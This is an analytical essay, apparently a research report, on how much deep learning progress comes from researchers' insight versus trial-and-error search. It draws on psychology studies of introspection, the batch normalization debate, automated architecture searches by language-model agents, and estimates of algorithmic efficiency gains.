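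*Takeoff Forecast* reports an informal poll of six AI safety researchers on how much their research speed depends on computation. The median answer was that ten times more computation would make their research only 1.18 times faster, and that a tenth of their current computation would slow it to 0.6 of its present speed. Kokotajlo and Lifland thought that researchers at leading companies depend more on computation, so they guessed that the same cut would slow those researchers to 0.4 of their present speed. If these answers are roughly right, replacing median researchers with the best would help more than a tenfold increase in computation. But the estimates come from different people doing different work, and researchers may find it easier to imagine losing computation than losing judgement.

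Kokotajlo and Lifland's estimates were soon used in forecasting. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), the successor to the April forecast, treats improvements in research taste as the most likely main driver of any rapid self-improvement by AI systems. It also states that only some of its parameters are based on data and the rest are intuitive guesses.

If some people really have much better taste than others, experienced researchers should agree to some extent about which projects are good. Baig, Joren and Benton tested this in *TASTE* while building a benchmark for AI models. They had ten AI safety researchers, with between six months and four years of experience, score 135 research proposals written by an AI model. Four researchers scored each proposal, first alone and then after discussing it in pairs. They then checked how often one researcher's preference between two proposals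 matched the preferences of the other pair.

| | All judgements | Strong confidence only |
|---|---|---|
| Before discussion | 53% | 59% |
| After discussion | 49% | 68% |

Guessing would give 50%. Discussion therefore did not improve agreement overall. Only the judgements that researchers still held with strong confidence afterwards were clearly better than chance, and there were just 65 of those comparisons. To select pairs for the benchmark, Baig and colleagues also required a large difference in scores, and agreement rose to 77%.

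This result counts against taste, but it has limits. Proposals from one AI model may all be about equally good, which would leave little to agree about. Feedback in safety research is also slower and less definite than a drop in perplexity, so people have fewer chances to learn from their mistakes. Nobody carried out the proposals, so even the 77% figure measures agreement, not success. Taste may also be more about knowing what to do after a surprising result than about judging plans, and a test on written proposals would miss that.

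### Alchemy and belief

Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, described his research taste in a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He looks for ideas that are simple and beautiful and that take the right kind of inspiration from the brain. In his account, a belief formed this way keeps a researcher going when experiments go against it. This matters because a bug can make a good idea fail, and a researcher who trusted every result would abandon the idea instead of looking for the bug.

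Eli Lilly's serotonin theory earned the same kind of credit. But this attitude would also keep a researcher working on a bad idea, and successful people are the ones who get invited to describe their methods. Sutskever's account is therefore good evidence of what one very successful researcher believes about research, but weak evidence that people who hold such beliefs succeed more often.

The best-known public argument on the subject came in December 2017, when Ali Rahimi, then at Google, accepted an award at the NIPS conference (now NeurIPS) for work with Benjamin Recht from ten years earlier. In the speech, Rahimi said that machine learning had become alchemy. Alchemists produced useful things, including advances in metallurgy, dyeing and glass-making, but their theories were wrong, and Rahimi didn't want society to depend on systems built that way. Rahimi called for simple experiments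 and theorems that would explain why common techniques work.

Yann LeCun, then the head of AI research at Facebook, replied online that the comparison was insulting and wrong. He argued that inventions have usually come before the theories that explain them, as the telescope came before the theory of optics and the steam engine before thermodynamics. He thought that insisting on theory first had already done harm by leading the field to neglect neural networks for years even though they worked.

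Rahimi and LeCun agreed that practice was ahead of theory but disagreed about how bad that was. Their agreement supports the view that few deep learning innovations came from a mathematical derivation. We can infer much less from it about weaker kinds of insight. For example, the people who built early steam engines had no theory of thermodynamics, but they did not find the design by assembling parts at random. They knew that steam expands and that cooling it creates a partial vacuum.

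### Whether people know where their ideas came from

So far, the researchers' reports have been vague or inconsistent. It is also unclear whether people can accurately describe their own thinking even when they try.

The classic evidence that people can misreport the reasons for their own choices is in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson. In one experiment, they laid out four identical pairs of stockings in a row and asked 52 shoppers which was the best. From left to right, 12%, 17%, 31% and 40% of shoppers chose each pair. Position clearly affected the choice, but the shoppers gave the quality of the stockings as their reason. None of them mentioned position, and nearly all denied its effect when asked directly.

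Nisbett and Wilson also drew on a 1931 study of problem-solving, which is closer to research. Norman Maier hung two cords from a ceiling, too far apart for a person to reach one while holding the other, and asked people to tie them together. The solution was to attach a weight to one cord and set it swinging. When people were stuck, Maier casually brushed a cord as he walked past, making it swing, and most then solved the problem within a minute. Even after persistent questioning, fewer than a third said they had used the hint. One, a psychology professor, described imagining monkeys swinging from trees.

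Maier gave some people a useless hint, twirling a weight on a cord, before he gave them the real one. They later said the useless hint had helped and the real one had not. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain their own behaviour largely by working out what would plausibly have caused it, as an outsider would. A researcher asked how an idea arose may do the same and sincerely report the most plausible route to it.

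But designing a neural network is not much like choosing stockings, because scientists often reason deliberately over weeks, talk to colleagues and write things down. The psychologist Kevin Dunbar therefore studied scientists at work, recording meetings at four leading molecular biology laboratories and comparing what happened there with interviews and written records (*How Scientists Think*, 1997).

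Dunbar counted 99 analogies in 16 of the meetings. Only two were to something outside biology, and most were to the same organism or a similar one. The scientists used analogies to solve practical problems and explain unexpected results, but rarely remembered them later. Dunbar compared them to scaffolding, which builders take down when the work is finished. Much of the reasoning was shared. One person would mention a result, another would draw a conclusion from it, and a third would suggest the next experiment, so none of them could have described the whole line of reasoning alone.

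Researchers who forget the analogy behind an innovation may replace it with a tidy argument, which would make the innovation look more like the product of pure reasoning. If they replace it with nothing, the innovation would look more like luck. Faulty memory therefore does not necessarily bias their accounts towards insight. Some researchers may also understand more than they can put into words and call a well-founded judgement a guess.

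Knowing how things turned out distorts memory in a more consistent direction. In *I Knew It Would Happen* (1975), Baruch Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked students to estimate the chances of various outcomes before President Nixon visited Beijing and Moscow. After the visits, they asked the students to recall their estimates. The students tended to remember giving higher chances than they actually had to outcomes they believed had happened. A researcher whose modification worked is likely to remember being more confident than they were, which would make the innovation seem more insight-driven.

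Scientific papers can add to the effect. In 1998 the psychologist Norbert Kerr coined the term HARKing, short for hypothesizing after the results are known, for presenting a post hoc explanation as if it had come first. Leslie John, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec (2012) surveyed over 2,000 psychologists about this and other questionable practices. In the ordinary version of the survey, 27% admitted to reporting an unexpected finding as one they had predicted from the start, compared with 35% in a version that rewarded honest answers. There is no comparable count for deep learning, and psychology's figures may not apply to it. Machine learning conferences often accept a method because it outperforms competing methods, so authors have less need to claim that they predicted the result. They still have a reason to open with a theory, because saying that they tried many methods and kept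 the best one makes a weak introduction.

### Batch normalization

The best-documented case of a doubtful explanation in deep learning is batch normalization, which Rahimi used as an example in the 2017 speech. Sergey Ioffe and Christian Szegedy introduced it in *Batch Normalization* (2015). Networks learn from small batches of examples, and the method rescales the signals inside the network separately for each batch. For a signal x, it subtracts the batch's mean μ and divides by its standard deviation σ, and then applies two learned numbers, γ and β:

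y = γ(x − μ)/σ + β

In practice, a tiny constant prevents division by zero.

Ioffe and Szegedy said they developed batch normalization to address a problem they called internal covariate shift. Each layer of a network learns from the output of earlier layers, which are also learning, so the distribution of its inputs keeps changing and it has to keep adapting. Batch normalization was supposed to speed up training by keeping these distributions more stable.

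The original image classifier took 31 million training steps to reach its best accuracy of 72.2%. Adding batch normalization alone reduced this to 13.3 million. Ioffe and Szegedy then raised the learning rate fivefold and changed several other settings, which reduced it to 2.1 million. When they tried the higher learning rate without batch normalization, training failed. Most of the improvement therefore depended on combining the new method with new settings.

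Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2018) tested the explanation in *How Does Batch Normalization Help Optimization?* They trained an image classifier with and without batch normalization and found little difference in how stable the distributions were, although the normalized network trained better. To undo the supposed benefit, they then added random noise after each normalization layer, changing the noise's mean and spread at every training step. This made the distributions less stable than in the network without batch normalization, but the noisy network still trained better than that one, and almost as well as the one with standard batch normalization.

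Santurkar and colleagues also measured how much the best direction for adjusting a layer changed when the earlier layers were updated, in case stability mattered in that sense. By that measure, batch normalization often left internal covariate shift the same or made it worse. They proposed instead that it makes the loss smoother, meaning that a small step in the parameters changes the loss and its slope less abruptly, so larger steps are safer. Other ways of rescaling the signals had a similar effect on training, even though they did not keep the distributions stable, and the researchers suggested that batch normalization's success might be partly luck.

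Their experiments are strong evidence against the original explanation because they changed the supposed cause directly and the benefit remained. The evidence for smoothness is less complete, since it comes from a few networks and a mathematical analysis under simplifying assumptions. *Understanding Batch Normalization* (Bjorck, Gomes and colleagues, 2018) attributes the benefit mainly to the higher learning rates that the method allows. The two accounts are compatible, because a smoother loss would be one reason higher learning rates work.

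In *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship* (2018), Zachary Lipton and Jacob Steinhardt criticised the field for failing to separate explanation from speculation. One of their examples was batch normalization. They pointed out that Ioffe and Szegedy never said how to measure the change in distributions, so readers could not check whether the method reduced it. Later papers nevertheless repeated the explanation as an established fact. Lipton and Steinhardt preferred the approach taken by the inventors of dropout, a method that randomly switches off parts of a network during training. The inventors compared dropout to sexual reproduction, but put this speculation in a section labelled as motivation, so readers would be less likely to mistake it for a result.

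None of this shows that Ioffe and Szegedy misreported where their idea came from. They may well have been thinking about covariate shift when they devised the method, just as people who drained marshes were thinking about bad air. They also had a better reason to try it, because researchers had known since the 1990s that networks train faster when their input data are normalized, and it was natural to try the same thing between layers.

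Some of their reasoning was also correct whatever the truth about covariate shift. Suppose that a layer adds a learned number b to its signal u, and that the network then subtracts the average. The average contains b as well, so b cancels out:

(u + b) − average(u + b) = u − average(u)

If the training procedure ignores how the average depends on b, it can keep changing b without changing the output, so the error never falls and b grows without limit. Ioffe and Szegedy saw this in early experiments, so they made the normalization part of the network so that training would account for its effect.

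If we believe the paper, batch normalization is insight-driven under the source rule. It is search-driven under the survival rule because its main explanation failed. If interviewed in 2015, the inventors would probably have described their motives truthfully but been wrong about why the method worked. A coder who treated that interview as evidence of "prior understanding of why the change should work" would have been misled, even though nobody had lied or forgotten anything.

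### Records made at the time

A defender of researchers' accounts can reply that most of these problems come from asking too late. In *Verbal Reports as Data* (1980), Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon argued that people can report fairly accurately what they are thinking about while they work on a task. Reports become unreliable when people have to reconstruct their thoughts afterwards or explain the causes of their behaviour, as Maier's participants did. On this view, a researcher's messages and notes from the week before the first training run are much better evidence than an interview three years later.

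Preregistration goes further by having researchers write down their hypothesis and planned test before they see any results, so they can't adjust the hypothesis to fit. In the strictest version, a Registered Report, a journal decides whether to publish a study from the plan alone. Anne Scheel, Mitchell Schijen and Daniël Lakens compared Registered Reports in psychology with ordinary papers in *An Excess of Positive Results* (2021). The first hypothesis was supported in 96% of the ordinary papers but in only 44% of the Registered Reports. Hindsight does not explain the whole difference, since journals also tend to reject negative results and researchers may choose Registered Reports for riskier ideas. But with 96% of first hypotheses supported, the ordinary papers are not an accurate record of what researchers in the field expected. Machine learning researchers tried the format at a NeurIPS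 workshop in 2020, but it remains rare in their field.

A single team could do something simpler and record its predictions before an experiment. The Qwen researchers, for example, could each have written down which two of the five gate positions would do best, and why, before they trained their models. Someone choosing at random would get both right one time in ten, and would do so in three separate experiments of this kind only once in a thousand. A few dated predictions would therefore be enough to distinguish knowledge from luck. The stated reasons would then show whether the knowledge was a derivation, a measured regularity or just a feel for what works.

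Logs would also help with the trial-count rule. Many teams already use software that saves the settings and results of every run, including unpublished failures. Automated searches can log every candidate, which human teams seldom do. But even a complete list of runs omits the candidates that researchers rejected without testing, so it doesn't show how many experiments their understanding helped them avoid. For example, if the Qwen team had done its algebra before running experiments, a coder would need the researchers' notes to know that they had considered three of the five gate positions.

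## What do automated searches show about search without human insight?

An automated search can log every candidate and the stated reason for each, including candidates that failed a check before training. Researchers can also change the information available to the program and run the whole search again, which they can't do with a human researcher. Automated search therefore provides the cleanest evidence of what search achieves by itself, but it still involves human insight. People decide what the program may change, and many recent searches use large language models to propose candidates. These models have learned from enormous amounts of text, including machine learning papers, so withholding papers during the search doesn't remove what the models learned in training.

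### Choosing from a menu that people wrote

From about 2016, researchers used programs to design networks by choosing from a fixed set of operations and connections, a method called neural architecture search. The choices were narrow. *Auto Researching, not hyperparameter tuning* (2026) points out that the programs arranged the inside of small building blocks and did not also search over loss functions or training schedules.

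Random search turned out to be hard to beat. In 2019 Liam Li and Ameet Talwalkar found that random search, with poor candidates stopped early, did at least as well as a leading search method on two standard benchmarks. A year later, Antoine Yang, Pedro Esperança and Fabio Carlucci compared each of eight methods with random picks from the set of designs that method could choose from. Many of the methods did little or no better than the average random pick, and the overall structure that people had designed mattered more than the details the programs searched for.

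In these results, picking candidates at random worked about as well as a clever search strategy. When nearly every candidate in a search space is good, most of the credit belongs to the people who designed the space rather than to the search. In terms of the propose-and-select model, the designers had raised the average quality of the candidates and narrowed the spread, so selection could add little.

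Ferreira, Wobbe and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?*, ran a similar comparison on a small language model. They used autoresearch, a program by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy in which a language model edits the code that trains a smaller one. They extracted 14 settings from the code, such as the number of layers and several learning rates, and chose a range for each. Each method ran three times, for 24 hours each time, on one processor. The score is bits per byte, which measures prediction error on unseen text, and the starting score was about 0.991. The language model doing the search is Qwen3.5 with 27 billion parameters, except in the last row.

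| Method | What it could change | Bits per byte | Runs that ran out of memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random search | 14 settings | 0.9873 | 56% |
| Language model | 14 settings | 0.9904 | 1% |
| CMA-ES, a statistical tuner | 14 settings | 0.9785 | 16% |
| TPE, another statistical tuner | 14 settings | 0.9768 | 11% |
| CMA-ES and language model together | 14 settings | 0.9763 | 15% |
| Language model | any of the code | 0.9814 | 12% |
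| Claude Opus 4.6 | any of the code | 0.9770 | 5% |

The statistical tuners use only the scores and no prior information about transformers, yet they easily beat the language model at choosing settings. The language model barely changed its starting settings and did worse than random search.

Four of the rows cover every combination needed to compute a Shapley value: no guidance (random search), guidance from the language model, guidance from CMA-ES, and guidance from both. Adding the language model makes the score 0.0031 worse than random search alone and 0.0022 better than CMA-ES alone. Its Shapley value is the average of these two effects, about −4% of the total improvement of 0.0110. This is smaller than the noise, since the three CMA-ES runs had a standard deviation of 0.0036. It is also weak evidence about the value of understanding in general, because most of what a language model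 knows about network design is useless for choosing 14 numbers. How much insight can contribute depends on how much the search is allowed to change. The strongest model tested caught up with the best tuner when it could edit any of the code.

Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Transformers Really Do It All?*, came closer to a search with no prior knowledge, though people still decided which parts of the network to replace. They replaced a transformer's fixed functions, including the kind that Shazeer had compared in feed-forward layers, with curves that could take almost any shape during training. They then froze the curves and trained new models with them. On some toy tasks, such as adding numbers, the new models learned two to three times faster, but a curve that suited one task often did worse than the standard function on another. On ordinary text the improvements were small,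 though they carried over to other datasets. Teney and colleagues see no direct practical use for them because the standard functions take less computation.

### ASI-ARCH

*Neural Architecture Discovery via Autonomous Evolution* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes ASI-ARCH, a search system that isn't limited to a fixed set of options. Its task was to improve DeltaNet, a form of linear attention. Linear attention keeps a fixed-size memory of the text instead of comparing every token with every other, so it needs less computation on long texts. A later revision of the paper adds reruns with newer models.

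Language models do nearly all the work, in a loop:

1. One model receives an earlier design from the ten with the highest scores, four more from the next 40, and relevant entries from a knowledge base. It writes a new design and a motivation for it.
2. Other checks reject near-copies of earlier ideas and faulty code, such as code that lets the network see future tokens.
3. The system trains the design with 20 million parameters on a billion tokens, and a debugging model repairs crashes.
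4. The score is an average of three parts: training loss, benchmark results, and a language model's opinion of the design's novelty, efficiency and elegance.
5. Another model compares the result with those of similar designs and writes an analysis, which the system stores. It also uses the weaknesses in the analysis to look up knowledge-base entries for the next round.

The knowledge base contains about 150 entries from about 100 papers on linear attention, so the search had a lot of human insight to draw on.

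The system ran 1,773 experiments, and 1,350 of the designs beat DeltaNet and passed the first set of filters. Xu and colleagues tested about 150 of these at 340 million parameters and counted 105 as successes. They then trained five at 1.3 billion parameters. The best averaged 52.01% across 14 benchmarks, compared with 51.04% for DeltaNet and 51.38% for Mamba2, a human-designed architecture. The other four scored between 51.11% and 51.79%. The paper reports that these models were trained on 15 billion tokens, but *ASI-Evolve* (Xu, Mi and colleagues, 2026) lists the same scores and reports 100 billion.

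The five designs gained 0.77 points on average on the benchmarks used in the search, but only 0.29 on six new ones. The smaller gain looks like the winner's curse, but the new benchmarks may just be less sensitive to this kind of change, since Mamba2 shows the same pattern and the search didn't select it. Mamba2 was 0.71 points ahead of DeltaNet on the search benchmarks and 0.13 behind on the new ones.

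A bigger problem is that the designs trained 18% to 32% more slowly than DeltaNet and used at least 40% more memory, so some of the five might not count as algorithmic innovations. Better-optimised code could narrow the gap.

### Where ASI-ARCH's ideas came from

Xu and colleagues then applied a rule very similar to the source rule to all the designs, including the failures. They prompted a language model to assign each component to one of three sources: the human literature, the system's own experience (its analyses of earlier experiments), or originality, meaning the system came up with it unaided.

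| Source | All 1,773 designs | Best 105 | The other 1,668 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literature | 51.7% | 48.6% | 51.9% |
| Experience | 38.2% | 44.8% | 37.7% |
| Originality | 10.1% | 6.6% | 10.4% |

Literature was the largest source in both groups. The best designs drew more on experience and less on originality. Xu and colleagues compare this to human science, where breakthroughs also depend on researchers' own experiments.

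There are two reasons to be careful with these figures. Xu and colleagues mention no second coder, so there is no kappa to judge the classification by. The classifier presumably also relied on the written motivations, which the model was instructed to base on experimental evidence and research. A model that follows such instructions will tend to credit its sources even when it would have had the same idea without them, and this alone could make measured originality low.

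The comparison also doesn't cleanly separate winners from losers, because about 1,200 of the other designs passed the first filters but nobody tested them at the larger size. Many of them might have joined the 105. The difference in experience is also modest, at 7 percentage points. A separate count found about three components per design, which suggests roughly 300 components in the best 105 and a sampling error of about 3 points.

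### Whether experience is insight or search

The largest uncertainty in the insight share comes from how we classify experience:

| What counts as insight | All designs | Best 105 |
|---|---|---|
| Literature only | 51.7% | 48.6% |
| Literature and originality | 61.8% | 55.2% |
| Literature and experience | 89.9% | 93.4% |

Counting experience as insight instead of search raises the share of the best designs' ideas attributed to insight by almost 45 percentage points. The best designs then appear to have relied on insight more than the average design did, rather than less. These are shares of ideas, so they don't measure how much any source improved performance.

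Experience is hard to classify because, like the Chinchilla scaling law, it comes from earlier trials, but the system has it before proposing the next design. The classification depends on whether the experience includes reasons why designs scored well or only a record of which ones did. A breeder who crosses the best plants of each generation uses only a record of results.

Xu, Mi and colleagues removed the component that writes analyses from ASI-Evolve, a successor to ASI-ARCH, but left the raw scores and logs. They ran the versions with and without it three times each on a geometry puzzle, fitting 26 circles into a square to maximize the sum of their radii. Without the analyses, the system started well but then stopped improving for a long time, although some runs eventually reached the best known scores. This suggests that the analyses contained something more useful than a ranking. The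 result is only suggestive for deep learning, because packing circles doesn't involve training networks.

Another test is whether experience from one search helps on a new problem. ASI-ARCH summarised its 105 best designs as general rules about routing and gating, then applied them to three other model families. Average scores rose by 2.05 points for GLA, 0.35 for Mamba2 and 0.14 for HGRN2. A list of good DeltaNet variants would have been little use for this. But GLA is built much like DeltaNet, the other two gains are small, and Xu and colleagues report a selected variant for each family. Most studies of research agents measure progress on a single problem, as *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026) points out, so evidence of this kind is scarce.

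It would be reasonable to split the category. A component that the system copied from a high-scoring parent counts as search. A component that it added for a stated reason arguably counts as insight if that reason had already held in a different design. Someone could use the stored motivations and analyses to make this distinction for all 1,773 designs.

### Agents that run training experiments

The best-known recent example is Karpathy's own run of autoresearch. The agent, a language model that can write and run code, changes the training script, trains a small model for five minutes and keeps the change if the score improves. Fortune (2026) reported that it ran about 700 experiments in two days and found about 20 useful changes, which is a success rate of about 3%.

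Together, the changes cut the time to match GPT-2, a 2019 language model, from 2.02 to 1.80 hours, a speed-up by a factor of 1.12, or about 0.6% per change. The agent found them on a 12-layer model, and Schmid, in *How Autoresearch will change Small Language Models adoption*, says they all carried over to a 24-layer one. Many of the changes corrected oversights in code that Karpathy had already tuned by hand. For example, one component lacked a multiplier, which left attention spread too thinly, and another had no regularisation (a penalty that discourages overfitting). These repairs are useful, but they wouldn't help a developer whose code didn't have the same faults. Schmid also notes that this was not a controlled study.

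Si, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, ran a more systematic test. Language models proposed ideas in plain English, an automated system turned them into code and ran them, and the results went into the prompt for the next round. One task was to shorten the training time of a model the size of the smallest GPT-2. After ten rounds of 80 ideas each, the best recipe took 19.7 minutes instead of 35.9. Human competitors had cut the time to 2.1 minutes by December 2025. The other task was to improve GRPO, a method that trains language models on problems with checkable answers. The search tried 500 ideas and raised accuracy from 48.0% to 69.4%, just above the 68.8% reached by the best student in a Stanford class.

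Si and colleagues also tested whether feedback mattered by comparing three rounds of search by GPT-5 with the same number of ideas proposed independently. The search did clearly better from the second round onwards. Since the number of trials was equal, the extra gain must have come from what the model learned from earlier trials, though it may have learned only to vary the ideas that had worked best.

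They then sorted the ideas into those that only changed existing settings and those that needed new code. The results for GPT-5 on the speed task are below. Lower loss is better, and the unmodified code had a loss of 3.255.

| Type of idea | Share of ideas | Average loss | Best loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes to settings | 15.4% | 3.254 | 3.195 |
| New code | 84.6% | 3.894 | 3.170 |

Ideas that needed new code were much worse on average but included the best result. In the propose-and-select model, this means a lower mean and a wider spread, so these ideas helped only because the system could test hundreds of them. There were also over five times as many of them as other ideas, which explains part of their advantage.

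Si and colleagues tried to train a smaller language model to propose better ideas by rewarding it for ideas that worked. Its average idea improved, but its best did not. By the end, 119 of every 128 ideas were versions of the same two simple changes, up from 51 at the start. Raising the average does little to help a search for the best idea if the ideas also become less varied.

The organisation of a search can matter as much as its size. In *AutoScientists* (2026), agents working in teams on Karpathy's task made seven accepted improvements in 93 experiments, while a single agent made none in 100. Neither the number of trials nor access to literature obviously explains the difference. A classification with only two categories, insight and search, would still have to assign the difference to one of them.

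Trials are also becoming harder to count. Agents in *Prime Agent* (2026) often tested an idea with little compute before training anything, for example by running a new optimizer on made-up gradients. Someone classifying the work would call this search if they counted every experiment, but analysis if they counted only training runs.

In *Building AI Research Teams for Autonomous Discovery of Linear Attention Architectures*, Liu, An and colleagues (2026) used 16 copies of GPT-6 Astra to try to improve GDN2, a successor to DeltaNet. The copies shared their results and took turns to propose designs. They made 80 attempts, 63 of which produced a trained and tested model with 150 million parameters. The winning design adds a second, simpler memory and updates it before the main one. At 1.3 billion parameters, it beat GDN2 in every category of test, by 1.9 points on common-sense questions and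 by less than a point on retrieving facts from a text.

The table lists these searches. The ASI-Evolve row covers a separate search that started with ten papers in its knowledge base and looked for improvements to GRPO.

| Search | Attempts | Kept | Result on larger models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASI-ARCH | 1,773 | 105 | best of five gained 0.97 points at 1.3 billion parameters |
| Autoresearch | about 700 | about 20 | 11% less training time with twice as many layers |
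| Si and colleagues, faster training | 800 | best recipe | not tested |
| Si and colleagues, GRPO | 500 | best recipe | not tested |
| ASI-Evolve, GRPO | 300 | 10 | 3 of the 10 improved significantly in every area tested at 14 billion parameters |
| Liu and colleagues | 80 | best design | ahead in every category at 1.3 billion parameters |

The largest of these models are still small by the standards of leading companies. Some gains carried over in every check, but most checks covered only a few hand-picked winners, and seven of ASI-Evolve's ten winners did not keep their gains.

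Automated searches are good evidence only if people publish the logs. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, classified 77 successive records in the public speed competition that Si and colleagues had adapted for their task. Four of them were credited jointly to AI agents and human co-authors. METR rated none of the four as a deep idea, though one agent discovered that the compiled code had been ignoring a setting for months. There was no information about how much the humans had directed the agents or how many attempts had failed, so the source of these gains is no better documented than it is for the records set by humans alone.

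### The experiment that would isolate insight

Researchers could measure what insight adds by running the same search twice, with the same proposing model, number of training runs and computation, but giving only one search prior understanding. This could be a derivation, such as the algebra for the Qwen gate, or a set of papers on how trained networks work. The difference in performance between the two winners would be insight's contribution when it is credited after search. Repeating both versions with a single candidate, so that there is no search, would supply the other two results needed to calculate a Shapley value.

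Liu's team came nearest to this. Each copy of the model normally had a profile of over 2,000 words on one scientific field, such as Bayesian filtering or computer memory caches. It covered the field's equations, when its ideas apply, where intuition fails and how its researchers approach problems. In a second run, the copies had no profiles. The score measures average improvement over GDN2 on language modelling, common-sense questions and retrieval.

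| Version | Best score |
|---|---|
| Full system | 1.04 |
| No profiles | 0.54 |
| No private notes from earlier attempts | 0.56 |
| Turns in fixed order, not by past success | 0.76 |

Without profiles, the search last improved at attempt 22, while the full system was still improving at attempt 68. The full system did not train more candidates than the others. At face value, the profiles account for 48% of the full system's best score if they are credited last. The average score of each team's first proposals would give a rough estimate of the other two entries.

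But each version ran only once. If the profiles had no effect, the team that had them would still have come out ahead half the time. The profiles also changed two things at once, giving the team knowledge and making its 16 members different from one another. Sixteen different personalities with no scientific content might have widened the search just as well.

The score itself is doubtful too. Judging from the published results, about three quarters of the winner's 1.04 came from retrieval, which rose from 28.9% to 50.0%. During the search, the test gave the model the first token of each answer and corrected it as it went along. When the models had to write the answers themselves, the winner's lead over GDN2 at the same size shrank from 21 points to 4. On one task with long texts, the winner's score fell from 98.4% to 1.0%. The search had favoured a design that was good at the test, so the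 difference of 0.50 between the two teams may not reflect a real difference between their architectures.

ASI-Evolve's circle-packing study ran each version of the system three times, including a version without the knowledge base. That version improved slowly and erratically at first, then jumped and kept improving. Prior knowledge seems to have saved time more than it raised the limit of what search could reach. It would therefore get a large share of the credit under the delay rule, but a much smaller share if only final scores after a long search were compared.

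ASI-ARCH's reruns compared a knowledge base compiled by people with one compiled by an AI system. The best score was 2.516 with the human version and 2.550 with the AI version. Two runs with the human version had differed by 0.085, so a gap of 0.034 is not evidence that either was better. No rerun left out the knowledge base.

A better experiment is feasible. For an 80% chance of detecting an effect, it would need about six runs of each version if the effect is twice the standard deviation between runs, or 17 if the two are equal. One group should receive text of the same length that lists earlier results without explaining them, to separate the effect of understanding from that of knowing what scored well. Researchers should then retrain the winners from scratch and compare them on tests not used in the search.

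The hardest part of such an experiment is keeping the understanding from the control group. Liu's agents could search the web whether or not they had profiles. Even without web access, models in Si and colleagues' study proposed ideas that closely resembled those in papers from the previous three months. Researchers could use findings that are unpublished or newer than the model's training data, but the model would still have been trained on most earlier work. The experiment can therefore measure how much one more piece of understanding adds to a well-informed search, but not what a search would achieve without any.

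## How much does the insight share change with the coding and the weighting?

Nobody can rerun past research without the understanding that researchers had, so a coder has to estimate the insight share of past progress by classifying real innovations and weighting each one by its gain. Two studies of language models provide weights, but they differ on the largest one.

### A total from published models

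In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Anson Ho, Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) estimated total progress without first identifying the innovations behind it. They gathered results for about 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. Then they fitted a version of the Chinchilla formula in which a model's parameters N and training tokens D count for more the later the model appeared:

L = A/(N·e^(aY))^α + B/(D·e^(bY))^β

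L is the loss, Y is the number of years since a starting date, and a and b are the rates at which algorithms make better use of parameters and data. Training computation is proportional to N times D, so efficiency grows at the rate a + b.

Across the versions of the formula that Ho and colleagues compared, the median time for the computation needed for a given performance to halve was 7.5 months, with a 95% interval from 1.7 to 22.5 months. Halving every 7.5 months for the nine years from 2014 to 2023 gives a gain of 2^(108/7.5), or about 22,000-fold, while halving every 22.5 months gives only about 28-fold. Ho and colleagues call the larger figure a naive extrapolation, and no comparison in their data shows a gain as large as 10,000-fold.

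The estimate may also suffer from selection bias. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, points out that the formula treats all developers in a given year as equally good. If developers with better algorithms choose to train on less data, the fit underestimates the effect of data and overestimates the effect of time. Experiments that held algorithms fixed found a β of about 0.37, while Ho and colleagues' fit gives about 0.04. As a first pass, Whitfill suggests that the rate of progress could be overstated ninefold, which would reduce the 22,000 to about 3. A figure that low is hard to reconcile with experiments in which the transformer alone saved more. The bias would run the other way if the developers with the best algorithms tend to have the most data.

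### A total from experiments

Gundlach and colleagues tried to find out which innovations could have produced a gain of that size. They first ran ablations on a 3.6-million-parameter transformer, retuning the learning rate each time and measuring the computation needed to reach a loss of 5.3.

| Change | Gain |
|---|---|
| Normalizing signals before each layer, not after it | 1.87 |
| AdamW, an optimizer that adapts the step size for each parameter, instead of plain gradient descent | 1.67 |
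| Rotary position encoding instead of sine waves | 1.44 |
| SwiGLU instead of GELU | 1.17 |
| A simpler form of normalization | 1.09 |
| Newer learning-rate schedules | under 1.05 |

These gains were far too small to explain the factor of 22,000, so the researchers tested whether any innovation becomes more valuable at larger scale. They trained LSTMs with up to 20.5 million parameters and transformers with up to 29 million, and fitted the curve L − 1.9 = A/C^α to each family. L is the loss, C is the training computation, and 1.9 is the loss that even a perfect model would have. The exponent α was 0.093 for a modern transformer, 0.089 for a "retro" one with four later changes undone, and 0.067 for the LSTM. Because the modern transformer's exponent is larger than the LSTM's, its advantage over the LSTM grows about 2.4 times with each tenfold increase in the transformer's computation.

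They extended the curves to 1.3 × 10²² arithmetic operations, their estimate of the computation used to train a typical notable model in 2023. For Chinchilla scaling, they assumed that Hoffmann and co-workers' formula was correct and calculated, without new experiments, how much computation a developer would have wasted by following Kaplan's recipe. For mixture of experts, a design that activates only part of the network for each token, they took a further twofold gain from the literature.

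The gains multiply to about 3,360, so their logarithms add up. The transformer's share, for example, is ln 352 / ln 3,360, or 5.86/8.12.

| Innovation | Gain | Share of the logarithm |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer, sized by Kaplan's recipe | 352 | 72% |
| Chinchilla scaling | 3.7 | 16% |
| Mixture of experts | 2 | 9% |
| Four later changes to the transformer, together | about 1.3 | 3% |

This falls short of 22,000 by a factor of 6.5. The real gap is probably wider, because Gundlach and colleagues count their total from 2012, while the 22,000 covers only 2014 to 2023. Halving every eight months from 2012 would give more than 90,000, about 28 times their total.

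### One coding decides the result

The next table gives the insight share for nine ways of coding the two largest innovations. "Half" assigns half of the logarithm to insight, as a Shapley value would if the idea and the experiments were both necessary. The table codes all the other innovations as search. Coding them all as insight instead would add 12 points to every entry.

| | Chinchilla as search | Chinchilla as half | Chinchilla as insight |
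|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer as search | 0% | 8% | 16% |
| Transformer as half | 36% | 44% | 52% |
| Transformer as insight | 72% | 80% | 88% |

The insight share is at least 72% if a coder credits the transformer to insight and at most 28% if they credit it to search, whatever they decide about everything else. The published record of how the inventors reached the design is too limited to settle which classification is right.

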